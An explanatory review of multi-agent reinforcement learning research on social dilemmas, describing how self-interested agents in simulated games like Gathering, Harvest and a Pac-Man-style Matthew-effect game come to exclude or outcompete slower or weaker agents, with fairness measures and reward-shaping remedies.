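# How self-interested learning agents exclude or exploit a weaker member, and what prevents it

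## What are social dilemmas, free-riding and independent rewards?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, where each agent's results depend on what the others do. Suppose two such agents, one fast and one slow, share a patch of apple trees. Each earns one point for every apple it picks and nothing for apples the other picks. After many rounds of practice, the fast agent typically picks nine apples a round and the slow agent picks one. The fast agent scores nine whether it just reached the trees first or learned to knock the slow agent out of the patch.

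Researchers describe such cases using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices. The central concept is the social dilemma, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if all act that way. Overfishing is a familiar example. Whether the two apple pickers are in a social dilemma depends on their exact rewards, and this affects which remedies could work.

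### Agents, returns and rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy gives each action a probability that depends on what the agent observes. Its return is the sum of its rewards over an episode (one complete play of the game), and training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected return. Later rewards are usually reduced by a discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, so that a reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. An apple 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 of an apple now if $\gamma = 0.99$, and almost nothing if $\gamma = 0.9$. The choice of $\gamma$ matters here because driving off a rival takes time now and yields apples only later.

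With several agents the standard model is the Markov game. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, list its parts: a set of states, a set of actions and a private observation for each agent, a transition rule that turns the current state and everyone's actions into the next state, and a separate reward function $r_i$ for each agent $i$. Agent $i$ tries to maximise

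$$V_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r_i(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the list of all the agents' actions. Other agents affect this sum only by changing the states or agent $i$'s own rewards. The slow agent's empty basket appears nowhere in the fast agent's $V_i$.

An independent reward counts only the agent's own gains, while a shared reward gives every member of a team the same amount. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies* (Grupen, Selman and Lee, 2021) compares the two in a chase game. Under independent reward, a pursuer scores only if it catches the prey itself, and under shared reward, every pursuer receives the sum of the team's rewards. In the orchard example, a shared reward would give each agent ten points, however they split the apples.

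Intermediate schemes exist too. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, a suite of test games, include one in which each of $n$ agents keeps a fraction $s$ of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others:

$$u_i = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j.$$

Setting $s = 1$ gives independent reward, and $s = 1/n$ gives every agent the team average. With $s = 0.8$, the two apple pickers would receive 7.4 and 2.6.

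An independent reward is different from an independent learner, which is an agent that learns from its own observations and rewards and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained agents of this kind in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. Each agent's learning appeared to the other only as changes in the environment, and neither agent reasoned about how its own behavior might affect what the other learned. Grupen and colleagues also trained their pursuers as independent learners, each updating its own policy, even in the runs where the pursuers shared a reward.

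### The dilemma conditions

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the best-known social dilemma. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017) describes a version in which the police hold two suspects in separate cells. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If only one testifies, that suspect goes free and the other serves three years. If both testify, each serves two years. Testifying shortens a suspect's own sentence whatever the other does, but when both testify, each serves a year longer than if both had stayed silent.

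Staying silent is cooperation and testifying is defection. Game theorists give the four possible payoffs to a player these letters:

- $R$, the reward when both cooperate;
- $S$, the "sucker" payoff for cooperating with a defector;
- $T$, the temptation payoff for defecting against a cooperator;
- $P$, the punishment when both defect.

If each year in prison counts as $-1$ point, the suspects' payoffs are $R = -1$, $S = -3$, $T = 0$ and $P = -2$. A two-player game is a social dilemma when $R > P$, $R > S$ and $2R > T + S$, and at least one of two further inequalities holds. The condition $2R > T + S$ makes steady cooperation better than taking turns exploiting each other.

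The two further inequalities describe different reasons to defect. Greed ($T > R$) means that a player does better by exploiting a cooperator than by cooperating with it. Fear ($P > S$) means that a player who expects the other to defect does better by defecting too. Leibo, Zambaldi and their co-authors illustrate the combinations of greed and fear with three classic games.

| Game | R | S | T | P | Motive for defecting |
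|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | greed |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | fear |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | greed and fear |

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses a Schelling diagram for larger groups. The diagram plots one player's payoffs from cooperating and from defecting against the number of other players who cooperate. These payoffs are $C(k)$ and $D(k)$ when $k$ of the other $N-1$ players cooperate. The group faces a dilemma if $C(N-1)$ is greater than both $D(0)$ and $C(0)$, and if $D(k) > C(k)$ for small $k$ (fear), large $k$ (greed), or both. With two players, these conditions reduce to the inequalities above, except for the one about taking turns.

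### Dilemmas played over many steps

An agent in an orchard walks, turns, picks and perhaps shoves, so its whole policy, rather than any single action, counts as cooperative or defecting. A sequential social dilemma is a Markov game in which such policies produce payoffs that meet the dilemma conditions. To check whether a game qualifies, Leibo and colleagues train agents under different conditions and sort the resulting policies into cooperators and defectors by a measure of behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks. They then match policies from the two sets against each other, average the returns into a table of $R$, $S$, $T$ and $P$, and test the inequalities.

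Sorting policies into cooperators and defectors can mislead, because the researcher chooses the measure and the cut-off points. Policies that fall between the cut-offs count as neither. If the measure is attacks, a fast agent that strips the trees without attacking its neighbour counts as a cooperator, even though the neighbour goes hungry.

Many of these games are also intertemporal, a term Hughes and colleagues use for games in which defecting is always the best policy over a short enough horizon and the damage to the group builds up later. An agent that learns by trial and error therefore experiences the benefit of defecting well before the harm.

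### Asymmetric dilemmas

Leibo and colleagues use the same payoffs $R$, $S$, $T$ and $P$ for both players, which assumes that the players are interchangeable. This assumption fails when one agent is fast and the other slow. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) write the conditions separately for each agent $i$, with payoffs $R_i, S_i, T_i, P_i$. They call a dilemma asymmetric if two agents differ in at least one payoff and each agent's own payoffs still satisfy all the conditions.

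Their worked example gives one of the two suspects above a prior conviction, which adds five years to any sentence. That suspect now faces $R = -6$, $S = -8$, $T = -5$ and $P = -7$. The order of the payoffs is unchanged, so the temptation and the fear are too. But the suspect with the record does worse by betraying a silent partner ($-5$) than the other suspect does by being betrayed ($-3$), so anyone comparing the raw sentences would mistake the betrayer for the victim. Which agent is disadvantaged can also depend on the outcome. In some asymmetric games that Demir and colleagues collect from earlier literature, one player is ahead under mutual cooperation and behind under mutual defection.

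The definition can exclude situations in which one agent is much weaker than the other. Say the orchard yields ten apples a round, and the agents can shove each other. If neither shoves, the fast agent picks six and the slow one four. If both shove, the slow agent rarely lands a shove and the split is eight to two. For the fast agent, $P = 8$ exceeds $R = 6$, which breaks the first condition. The fast agent has nothing to gain from peace, so this is a conflict that the stronger side wins rather than a social dilemma. A large enough advantage can thus take a situation out of the class that most of this research studies, and any remedy that relies on cooperation benefiting everyone then has nothing to offer the stronger agent.

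### The test games

Most of the experiments use a few small simulated worlds. In Gathering, which Leibo and colleagues introduced, two players collect apples worth one point each, and every apple reappears after a fixed delay. Either player can fire a beam, and two hits remove the target from the game for a set number of steps. Firing earns no points, so the only reason to fire is to compete for apples.

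Harvest, or the commons game, adds a resource that the players can destroy. Apples grow back faster where more apples remain nearby, and a patch picked bare stays bare until the episode ends. The original version, in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), has a beam that removes its target for 25 steps. Hughes and colleagues replaced this time-out with a fine that takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target. The two versions test different things, because only the time-out removes a rival from the patch.

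In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only while a separate body of water stays clean enough. Waste keeps building up in the water, and removing it earns no points. Each episode starts with too much waste for any apples to grow, so someone has to leave the field and clean the water before anyone can collect apples. Hughes and colleagues class Cleanup as a public goods dilemma, where individuals must give something up to provide a resource everyone shares, and Harvest as a commons dilemma, where individuals must resist using up a shared resource.

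The game Coins has two players, Red and Blue, and coins in both colours. A player gains one point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) reports that selfish agents learn to grab every coin. If half the coins each agent takes are the other's colour, the gains and losses cancel, and each agent's score averages zero.

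In predator-prey, several pursuers chase one prey. Lowe and colleagues make the pursuers slower than the prey, so running straight at it rarely works. Grupen and colleagues train three pursuers and lower their speed step by step from 1.2 to 0.4 while the prey moves at 1.0. All three slow down together, so the handicap doesn't make any one pursuer weaker than the others.

The standard rules in general also put identical agents in identical positions. Demir and colleagues built unequal versions. In one form of Harvest, five agents earn half a point per apple and five earn one and a half; in another, five have a wider beam. Their unequal Coins games change what a coin is worth to each player, or make more coins of one player's colour appear when that player steals. None of these variants contains an agent that is simply slow. The games are still in use. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues,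 2026) rebuilds Cleanup and Harvest with hidden rules to test agents that run on large language models.

### Four measures of the outcome

A single agent's return is a poor measure of how a group is doing. Perolat and colleagues therefore introduced four group measures for Harvest, and later work has largely kept them. For $N$ agents and an episode of $T$ steps, $R^i$ now denotes agent $i$'s return, the undiscounted sum of its rewards. Each measure is an average over episodes.

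Efficiency is the total reward per step:

$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_{i} R^i}{T}\right].$$

Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, the usual index of income inequality:

$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |R^i - R^j|}{2N\sum_{i} R^i}.$$

For returns of 9 and 1, the double sum counts the gap of 8 once from each side, which makes 16. The denominator is $2 \times 2 \times 10 = 40$, so the Gini coefficient is 0.4 and equality is 0.6. An equality of 0.6 is low for two agents, because $E$ equals $1/N$ when one agent takes everything, which makes their minimum 0.5. The minimum for ten agents is 0.1, so scores from groups of different sizes are not directly comparable. The formula also fails when total returns are zero or negative, as they can be in Coins.

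Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their rewards:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} t^i\right], \qquad t^i = \mathbb{E}\left[t \mid r^i_t > 0\right].$$

In a run of 1,000 steps, a group that strips the orchard in the first 100 steps scores below 100, while one that picks at an even pace scores about 500.

Peace is the average number of agents in play, meaning not serving a time-out:

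$$P = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[NT - \sum_{i}\sum_{t} I(o^i_t)\right]}{T},$$

where $I(o^i_t)$ is 1 if agent $i$ is out of the game at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. Peace helps with the question that the nine-to-one score left open. If the fast agent won by speed alone, peace is 2. If it kept the slow agent out for 200 of 1,000 steps, peace is $(2000 - 200)/1000 = 1.8$.

All four measures describe the group as a whole, and the equality score is the same whichever agent has the nine apples. So an experiment on unequal agents has to report returns and time-outs separately for each type of agent, as Demir and colleagues do.

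### Exclusion, exploitation and free-riding

The slow agent can score low for several reasons. Exclusion is keeping another agent from reaching a resource by blocking, removing or outrunning it. In Gathering, a player excludes its rival by tagging it and then picking apples alone. Exploitation is gaining from another agent's effort or restraint while leaving it worse off than it would be under mutual cooperation. Blue exploits Red's restraint when it takes coins of both colours while Red takes only red ones. Free-riding is enjoying a benefit that others provide without contributing to it. In Cleanup, an agent free-rides when it waits among the apple trees while another agent clears the waste.

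Where work is involved, we can distinguish exclusion from exploitation by removing the weaker agent from the game and checking whether the stronger one's return rises or falls. In Gathering, it rises because the stronger agent no longer has to compete for apples. In Cleanup, it collapses if the weaker agent was the only one cleaning. The test is less useful when the stronger agent exploits restraint. A greedy harvester benefits when a neighbour leaves the last apples on the tree, but it would do at least as well with no neighbour.

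An agent can free-ride without exploiting anyone, and the free-rider may be the weaker member. In Cleanup, a slow agent might clear so little waste that its work has no effect on how many apples grow. If it stays in the field and eats while a fast agent cleans, it is free-riding, but the fast agent is no worse off than if both had cleaned. A rule that punished whoever cleaned least would still punish the slow agent.

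## Do learning agents drive a slower or weaker agent away from resources?

An agent can exclude a slower rival actively, by hitting it with a beam or blocking its way, or passively, by reaching the apples first. The slower agent gets few or no apples in both cases, but removing the beam stops only active exclusion.

In experiments, agents learn to knock one another out of an orchard even when all of them are equally able, and when only one agent has a beam, it uses the beam to hold a territory. Fast agents also take the larger share of a resource without any weapon. There is much less evidence that fast agents learn to knock a slow one out of the game, which is the behavior the question most naturally suggests.

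### Equal agents with a beam

Perolat and colleagues described active exclusion in detail in 2017. They placed twelve equally able agents in Harvest for episodes of 1,000 steps. Each agent trained its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much future reward each action will bring. Since a hit removes its target for 25 steps, an agent would need 40 hits to keep one rival out for a whole episode, and aiming each hit takes time away from picking apples.

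An apple's chance of growing back depends on how many others remain within two squares of it. With more than four, the chance is 10% per step. It falls to 5% with three or four, 1% with one or two, and zero with none.

Training went through three phases. Perolat and colleagues call the first phase, which lasted about 900 episodes, "naivety". The agents began by moving at random and gradually learned to head for the densest patches of apples. They found no use for the beam and soon stopped firing it, and apples stayed plentiful throughout each episode.

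The agents then became so efficient at picking apples that they stripped the orchard by about halfway through each episode, after which nothing grew back. At the low point, they gathered fewer than half as many apples as they had at the start of training, when they moved at random.

Maturity began around episode 1,500, when the agents learned that hitting a rival while apples were scarce left more for the shooter. Leibo and colleagues had found a similar link between scarcity and aggression in Gathering. As training continued, the agents in Harvest also fired when apples were less scarce. Peace fell steadily, but efficiency and sustainability rose until they slightly exceeded their original levels.

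More fighting led to more apples because every hit removed a harvester from the orchard for a while, which gave the trees time to recover. When Perolat and colleagues trained agents without the beam used for these hits, the harvest was much less sustainable. A group's total can therefore rise because its members keep excluding one another. A researcher who looked only at the total would count that as a success, regardless of which agents were excluded most.

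The twelve agents also could not tell one another apart, because each saw itself in blue and every other player in red. If one of them had been slow, the others could not have identified it by colour. They could have learned to hit whoever was close to the apples, or perhaps whoever moved slowly, but not to target one particular player.

### One agent with a beam

Perolat and colleagues ran Harvest with one agent that could fire the beam and eleven that couldn't, to see whether an agent would use the beam to claim a piece of land. The eleven move just as fast, but they are the weaker members by this report's definition because they are less well equipped.

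The armed agent learned to patrol a small part of the map and to remove others that entered it. It covered less ground than the unarmed agents but collected more apples. Inside its territory, it picked slowly enough for the apples to keep growing back. The unarmed agents picked the rest of the map, which was most of it, bare.

This is clear evidence that a better-equipped agent actively excluded others, and weaker evidence that exclusion made them poor. The others lost access to one territory, but they also destroyed the much larger area still open to them, and Perolat and colleagues attribute the gap in returns to that destruction.

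Their Schelling diagrams of taggers and non-taggers show that having fewer taggers didn't always benefit the non-taggers. Late in training, a player with a tagging policy earned more than one without it in every mix of the two. The only equilibrium was therefore for everyone to tag, although the group did best with seven non-taggers. But when more than five players were non-taggers, turning one more tagger into a non-tagger lowered the returns of the other non-taggers, presumably because less tagging meant more competition for apples.

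In 2026, Demir and colleagues tested a smaller difference in equipment. In their wide-beam version of Harvest, all ten agents can fire, but five have a wider beam. With plain independent rewards, the group settled into frequent fighting, and the five agents with the wider beam zapped more effectively. This is again active exclusion.

In their variant with unequal pay, however, the low-paid agents were more aggressive, so a weaker member can do more of the excluding.

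Demir and colleagues don't explain this difference. It more likely comes from the training process than from need, since the size of the rewards affects how quickly the network's estimates change. Need doesn't explain it because an agent with an independent reward is trained only on its own rewards, and multiplying them all by a constant leaves the ranking of its policies unchanged. If firing at a neighbour is worthwhile when an apple is worth half a point, it is also worthwhile when an apple is worth one and a half.

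### Walls and early leads

Agents can more easily exclude others from a region with an entrance they can guard. Perolat and colleagues built four maps with separate apple-growing regions and gave all twelve agents a beam. The agents' shares of the apples were more unequal on the maps where an agent could more easily keep others out.

To see whether the same agent kept earning the highest rewards, they also identified the top earner on each map over the first 1,000 episodes and followed it through the rest of training.

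| Map | Lead of the early winner |
|---|---|
| One entrance to each region | Large, but temporary |
| One entrance to each region, with apples denser in one region | Lasting |
| Three entrances to each region | None |
| No inner walls | None |

The early winner was the first agent to learn how to defend a region. Where all regions were equally good, the others eventually caught up, perhaps because each could learn to hold a region of its own. On the map with one richer region, the others never caught up. Apples there were denser and grew back faster, so whoever held that region could collect more than an agent holding any other.

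These agents started out equal, but one ended up far ahead. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) found something similar in a much simpler game in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They trained 300 populations of six identical agents to play repeated rounds of Chicken against one another for individual rewards. In each round, both players choose hawk or dove. A hawk that meets a dove scores 5 and the dove loses 2. Two doves score nothing, and two hawks lose 10 each.

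In each population, the agents settled into a stable pecking order in which one member of every pair usually played hawk and the other usually gave way. Giving way makes sense for the subordinate agent, because losing 2 is better than losing 10. The orders were arbitrary. The 300 populations produced 248 different ones, and none appeared in more than three populations.

The payoffs favour such a hierarchy. A hawk and a dove score 3 between them, while two doves score 0, so a pair does best when exactly one gives way. The agents learned an arrangement in which the same one always gave way, although they could have taken turns. An agent's only information was its opponent's identity, and when Rachum and colleagues gradually removed that information, they found that the hierarchies depended on it.

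In a single run, a slow agent might end up at the bottom of the order by chance. To show that the other agents exclude it *because* it is slow, a researcher needs many runs, and ideally a comparison in which a different agent is the slow one.

### Fast agents against slow ones

Perolat and colleagues put fast and slow players into Harvest together. In an appendix, they plot the average return of each type against the number of slow players, during training and at the end. They do the same for agents with large and small neural networks, and for agents that discount the future lightly or heavily. But they don't state how slow the slow players were or discuss the comparison. Returns alone also wouldn't show whether the fast players had tagged the slow ones or just outrun them.

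A year later, Sun, Chang and colleagues tested this more directly in *Designing Non-greedy Reinforcement Learning Agents with Diminishing Reward Shaping* (2018). They were concerned that strong agents would leave weak ones "starving". They used a small version of Gathering on a five-by-five grid. Apples appear only on some of the central squares, and by default each grows back after five rounds. The agents start in the corners and play for 1,000 rounds.

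In the two-player game, the stronger agent makes two moves per round and the weaker agent makes one. In the three-player game, the strongest makes three and the weakest makes one. Each agent learns independently with its own deep Q-network. The agents can see the whole map, including each other's positions, but not each other's scores.

The second game, Hunter Prey, has the same differences in speed. Several hunters chase a single prey, and a new prey appears only after a hunter catches the current one. To speed up training, the hunters also receive a small reward for moving closer to the prey.

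The faster agent took the larger share in these games under ordinary rewards because it covered more ground. This exclusion was passive, since the agents could only move or stand still and could not fire at rivals. The experiment therefore could not show whether the faster agent would also have learned to shoot the slower one.

Sun and colleagues use entropy to measure how evenly the agents divide the resources. If agent $i$ collects $A_i$ out of a total of $A_{\text{total}}$, then

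$$H = -\sum_i \frac{A_i}{A_{\text{total}}} \log_2 \frac{A_i}{A_{\text{total}}}.$$

For two agents, $H$ is 1 when they share equally and 0 when one takes everything. The nine-to-one split from the first section gives 0.47. Sun and colleagues report the total alongside $H$, because two agents that each took one apple and then sat idle would also score 1.

*Embodiment-Induced Coordination Regimes in Tabular Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Atif, Haji and colleagues, 2026) varies agents' speed but doesn't test whether teammates would outrun a slow companion. It compares independent learning with a method that evaluates all the predators' or prey's actions jointly. Agents move one or two squares per step on an eight-by-eight grid, and each square uses a unit of stamina. Speed varies between predators and prey, but all the predators in a given run are equally fast, as were the pursuers that Grupen and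 colleagues slowed down, so no team contains a weaker member.

### A reward that shrinks after recent gains

Sun and colleagues also proposed a remedy, based on the economic idea that each additional unit of a good is worth less to someone who already has plenty. They multiply an agent's reward by a factor that depends on what it has recently earned:

$$R'(s_t, a_t, I_t) = R(s_t, a_t) \times F(I_t), \qquad I_t = \sum_{k=1}^{W} R(s_{t-k}, a_{t-k}).$$

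Here $I_t$ is the agent's total reward over the last $W$ rounds. The window is five rounds in Gathering and ten in Hunter Prey. Sun and colleagues tried three forms of the factor $F$, each with a setting $\tau$:

- an exponential, $F = e^{-I_t/\tau}$;
- a step, where $F$ is 1 up to $\tau$ and 0 beyond it;
- a negative step, where $F$ is 1 up to $\tau$ and $-1$ beyond it, so that a further apple counts as a loss.

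With the exponential and $\tau = 2$, for example, an apple is worth 0.37 points to an agent that has picked two in the last five rounds, and 0.14 points to one that has picked four. The agent then has less reason to hurry to the next apple, and a slow neighbour has a better chance of reaching it. The rule applies to every agent but has little effect on the slow one, which seldom earns enough to trigger it.

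Under this rule, an agent needs to remember only its own recent rewards, whereas a shared reward requires adding up everyone's. The rule also isn't meant to produce an equal split. Sun and colleagues wanted the stronger agent to keep some advantage, and it did in their experiments.

The weaker agent's share rose significantly. Sun and colleagues recommend the step function because it worked over a wider range of $\tau$. By their formula, a larger $\tau$ lets an agent take more before its reward drops, which should make it greedier, but they report that raising $\tau$ generally made the stronger agent *less* greedy with both step functions. Either the formula or the reported effect is probably misstated, so anyone using the method should test $\tau$ first.

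The remedy also tends to reduce the total supply of apples. An apple grows back only after someone has picked it, so an agent that leaves apples on the tree slows regrowth.

The rule's more serious weakness is that it stops working when resources are scarce. Sun and colleagues varied how quickly apples returned in the two-player game, using the step function with $\tau = 6$. The rule reduced the fast agent's dominance when apples returned after five rounds, but made no significant difference when they took 20.

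If apples can grow on all nine squares in the middle of the grid and each returns after five rounds, the grid can supply up to nine apples in a five-round window, enough for a fast agent to pass the threshold of six. If each takes 20 rounds to return, the grid supplies little more than two apples per window on average. Even an agent that took them all would usually stay far below the threshold, and its reward would never shrink.

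Sun and colleagues consider this an advantage, because they wanted strong agents to hold back only after getting enough for themselves. But it leaves the weaker agent unprotected when food is scarcest. Lowering the threshold would help, but whoever sets it would have to know in advance how scarce the apples will be.

In games with a beam, satisfied agents might also shoot rivals more, because an agent whose next few apples are worth nothing loses less reward by taking time to shoot. The agents in these experiments had no beam, so the results don't show whether satisfied agents would leave their neighbours alone or use the break to shoot them.

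### When winning makes an agent stronger

Sun and colleagues kept the gap in speed constant in their games, but in many real competitions the gap grows because the winner can invest its gains. In *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, Jiang and Lu (2019) built a game around this growing gap and named the game after the Matthew effect, the tendency of the rich to get richer.

Ten agents modelled on Pac-Man chase three stationary ghosts. They start with random sizes and speeds, and the highest possible starting speed is about 2.3 times the lowest. An agent eats a ghost by coming within its own body size of it, so a large agent needs less precision. Eating a ghost earns the agent one point and makes it bigger and faster, and the ghost reappears somewhere else. An agent reaches the maximum speed, about seven times the lowest starting speed, after eating 22 to 28 ghosts, depending on where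 it started.

Jiang and Lu trained self-interested agents in five runs with episodes of 1,000 steps. On average, the richest agent ate 202 ghosts and the poorest ate one, while an equal split would have given each about 79. This is also passive exclusion, because no agent could attack or remove a rival.

Jiang and Lu also ran the game with agents that moved at random, and the comparison is revealing.

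| | Random agents | Self-interested learners |
|---|---|---|
| Total ghosts eaten | 84 | 791 |
| Richest agent | 22 | 202 |
| Poorest agent | 1 | 1 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.93 | 0.86 |

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the agents' incomes divided by their mean, so a higher value means more inequality. It was about the same in both conditions, and the richest agent took roughly a quarter of the ghosts in each. The rules of the game already produced this inequality, so learning didn't create it. Learning made the group more than nine times as productive, but the poorest agent got none of that gain.

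All ten agents also shared the weights of a single neural network, so the poorest agent was as well trained as the richest but was held back by its slower body. Sharing weights departs from fully independent learning, and it made it harder for the strong agents to develop their own tactics. The result shows how much inequality differences in speed alone can produce, but it can't show what strong agents would learn to do to weak ones.

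In another game, Jiang and Lu found that agents of equal ability could still shut one another out. Four identical agents share a grid with one resource, and an agent earns a point for each step it stands on the resource. Two agents can't occupy the same square. Self-interested agents kept the resource in use 96% of the time, but the most successful one held it for 88% of the steps and the least successful never got it.

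This case falls between active and passive exclusion. The winner reaches the resource first and then blocks everyone else by staying there. *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) repeated the game, and self-interested learning again produced the most unequal results of the methods compared. However, the resource moves to a new place in each episode, so an agent that goes without in one episode may get it in the next, a chance that a slow agent would not have.

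*DECAF* (2025) uses a version of the Matthew-effect game in which four of the ten agents start out larger and therefore faster. It assigns each resource to a particular agent, soAgents that are faster can't take resources meant for slower ones, though they still collect their own sooner and grow with each success. *DECAF* therefore studies how to allocate resources fairly among unequal agents, rather than whether fast agents beat slow ones to them.

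### Agents that learn slowly

An agent can also be slow to learn. Demir and colleagues list differences in learning ability as a topic for future work. A month earlier, Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026) had studied one such difference among simulated commuters in *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*.

In one experiment, 200 agents travelled repeatedly to the same destination, 100 from each of two starting points. Each agent's only goal was to shorten its own journey, and some links became slower as more agents used them. The agents learned by Q-learning, which estimates how good each route is and moves that estimate part of the way towards each new result. The fraction it moves is called the learning rate. The average rate was 0.2, but one group could learn up to five times as fast as the other. At that extreme, the fast learners moved their estimates a third of the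 way towards the latest result after each trip, and the slow learners about 7% of the way.

The first network was based on Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes traffic worse. Michailidis and colleagues connected two existing routes with a link that takes no time to travel. If everyone then settled on a route they couldn't improve by switching alone, they would all crowd onto the same roads, and total travel time would rise from 300 to 400.

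Neither group had a lasting advantage when both learned at the same rate, but when the rates differed, the slower learners had longer journeys once the new link was open, whichever starting point they used. The gap was widest when the ratio of learning rates was five to one, and it persisted to the end of training. Total travel time was about the same as with equal rates, so a planner who looked only at the total would have missed the gap.

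This experiment is a better-controlled test of a weakness than most of those above. Michailidis and colleagues repeated each run 40 times and swapped which group was slow, so the result is unlikely to be an accident. But the exclusion is passive and milder than in the orchard. No agent could block another, and a slow learner could still take any route open to its group, though it spent more of its time on bad ones.

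On a simplified map of the Amsterdam metro, the result depended on which lines the network included. Before the city opened its North–South line in 2018, western travellers had only one route, and the fast learners' advantage faded with time. With the new line, western travellers who learned more slowly than eastern ones were left with longer journeys than they would have had at equilibrium. When a further, hypothetical line was added, agents with some combinations of learning rates never reached the efficient equilibrium, and in several of these runs the slow learners never caught up.

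## Why does exclusion pay, and when do agents learn it?

Removing a rival benefits the shooter when the apples the rival would have picked outnumber those the shooter loses by stopping to aim. A slow rival is easier to hit than a fast one and less likely to hit back, but it also picks fewer apples, so removing it frees less food. Whether it is the better target depends on how scarce the apples are, how long a removal lasts and how far apart the agents are in ability. An agent also has to discover that removing a rival is beneficial, and some never do.

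### How a stray shot becomes a habit

In Leibo and colleagues' Gathering game, an agent has eight actions: step in any of four directions, turn left or right, stand still, or fire its beam. At the start of training it chooses among them at random, so it fires on about one step in eight, or some 125 times in an episode of 1,000 steps. Most of these shots hit nothing, but occasionally two hit the other player and remove it from the game for a while.

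Firing earns nothing, so the immediate reward gives the agent no reason to repeat it. The credit arrives later, when the agent's deep Q-network corrects $Q(s,a)$, its estimate of the future reward from action $a$ in situation $s$:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b)\right).$$

Here $r$ is the reward for that step, $s'$ is the situation that follows, $b$ is any action the agent could take there and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. While the rival is away, the agent finds apples that the rival would have taken, so its estimates for situations without the rival go up. The term $\gamma \max_b Q(s',b)$ then passes most of that value back to the action that led there, the second hit. Further updates pass it back to the first hit, and then to turning towards the rival.

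Each agent also stores its last 100,000 steps, about 100 episodes' worth, and trains on random samples from them. One lucky removal can therefore feed many updates. Meanwhile the share of random actions falls from 100% to 10%, and the agent increasingly does whatever has the highest estimate. If that is firing at a nearby rival, it produces more experience in which a removal came just before a run of apples. In Gathering, differences in how often agents fired appeared early in training and mostly lasted. Where the rate changed later, it almost always rose. (In Harvest, by contrast, the shooting came late.)

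Exclusion leaves the victim with less rewarded experience to learn from, because an agent that spends 40% of each episode out of the game has 40% fewer steps in which to find apples. That should make a slow agent worse at picking apples too, although none of these experiments measured the effect separately. One result is consistent with such an effect. When Leibo and colleagues let agents store a million steps instead of 100,000, the agents fired less. They think this is because extra experience of the other player helps an agent dodge more than it helps it aim. If so, an agent with less experience would be worse at dodging and therefore easier to exclude.

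An agent can end up removing the slow member most often without being able to tell which member is slow. Its reward is the number of apples it collects, and it sees a picture of the squares around it, with nobody's speed or score marked. But a slow rival stays in the line of fire longer, so shots at it succeed more often and the estimated value of firing rises faster. A slow rival also takes longer to get back to the trees after being removed, so the removal lasts longer in practice. And it is less often in a position to fire back.

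### A worked example

These numbers are illustrative and don't come from an experiment. A patch yields 0.5 apples a step, and two agents pick everything it yields. A removed agent is gone for 25 steps, during which the patch yields 12.5 apples. The shooter loses four steps of picking while it takes aim.

| | Slow rival | Equal rival |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's share of the apples | one third | one half |
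| Apples gained during the removal | 4.17 | 6.25 |
| Apples lost while aiming | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| Net gain | 2.83 | 5.25 |

Both removals pay, and the equal rival is the better target, because it was taking more. But an equal rival may come back and do the same to the shooter, which would then lose its own half of the patch for 25 steps, or 6.25 apples. If this happens with probability $p$, the expected gain from shooting the equal rival is $5.25 - 6.25p$. Suppose the slow rival never manages to retaliate. It is then the better target only if

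$$p > \frac{5.25 - 2.83}{6.25} \approx 0.39.$$

The threshold falls if the slow rival is easier to hit. If aiming takes two steps instead of four, the net gain rises to 3.5 apples and the threshold drops to 0.28.

A slow agent could protect itself by retaliating, even if it fights less well than its rival. The shooter holds two thirds of the patch when its rival is slow, so it would lose 8.33 apples during a spell out of the game. A 34% chance of retaliation would therefore cancel the whole gain from shooting the slow agent, compared with 84% for an equal rival.

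When apples are plentiful, neither removal benefits the shooter. If it always has another apple within reach, a rival's absence doesn't increase its harvest, and it wastes the four steps it spends aiming.

The same sum works for any rival. If the rival's share is $x$, a removal lasts $L$ steps and aiming takes $a$ steps, then removal pays (leaving retaliation aside) when

$$L\,x > a\,(1-x), \qquad \text{that is, when} \quad x > \frac{a}{L+a}.$$

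With $L = 25$ and $a = 4$, the threshold is about 14%.

### Scarcity and patience

To test the effect of scarcity, Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to reappear in Gathering and how long a tagged player stayed out. They trained two equally able agents for 40 million steps in each setting and counted how often the agents fired. Agents fired a lot when apples were slow to return or removals were long, and much less when apples were abundant or removals were short.

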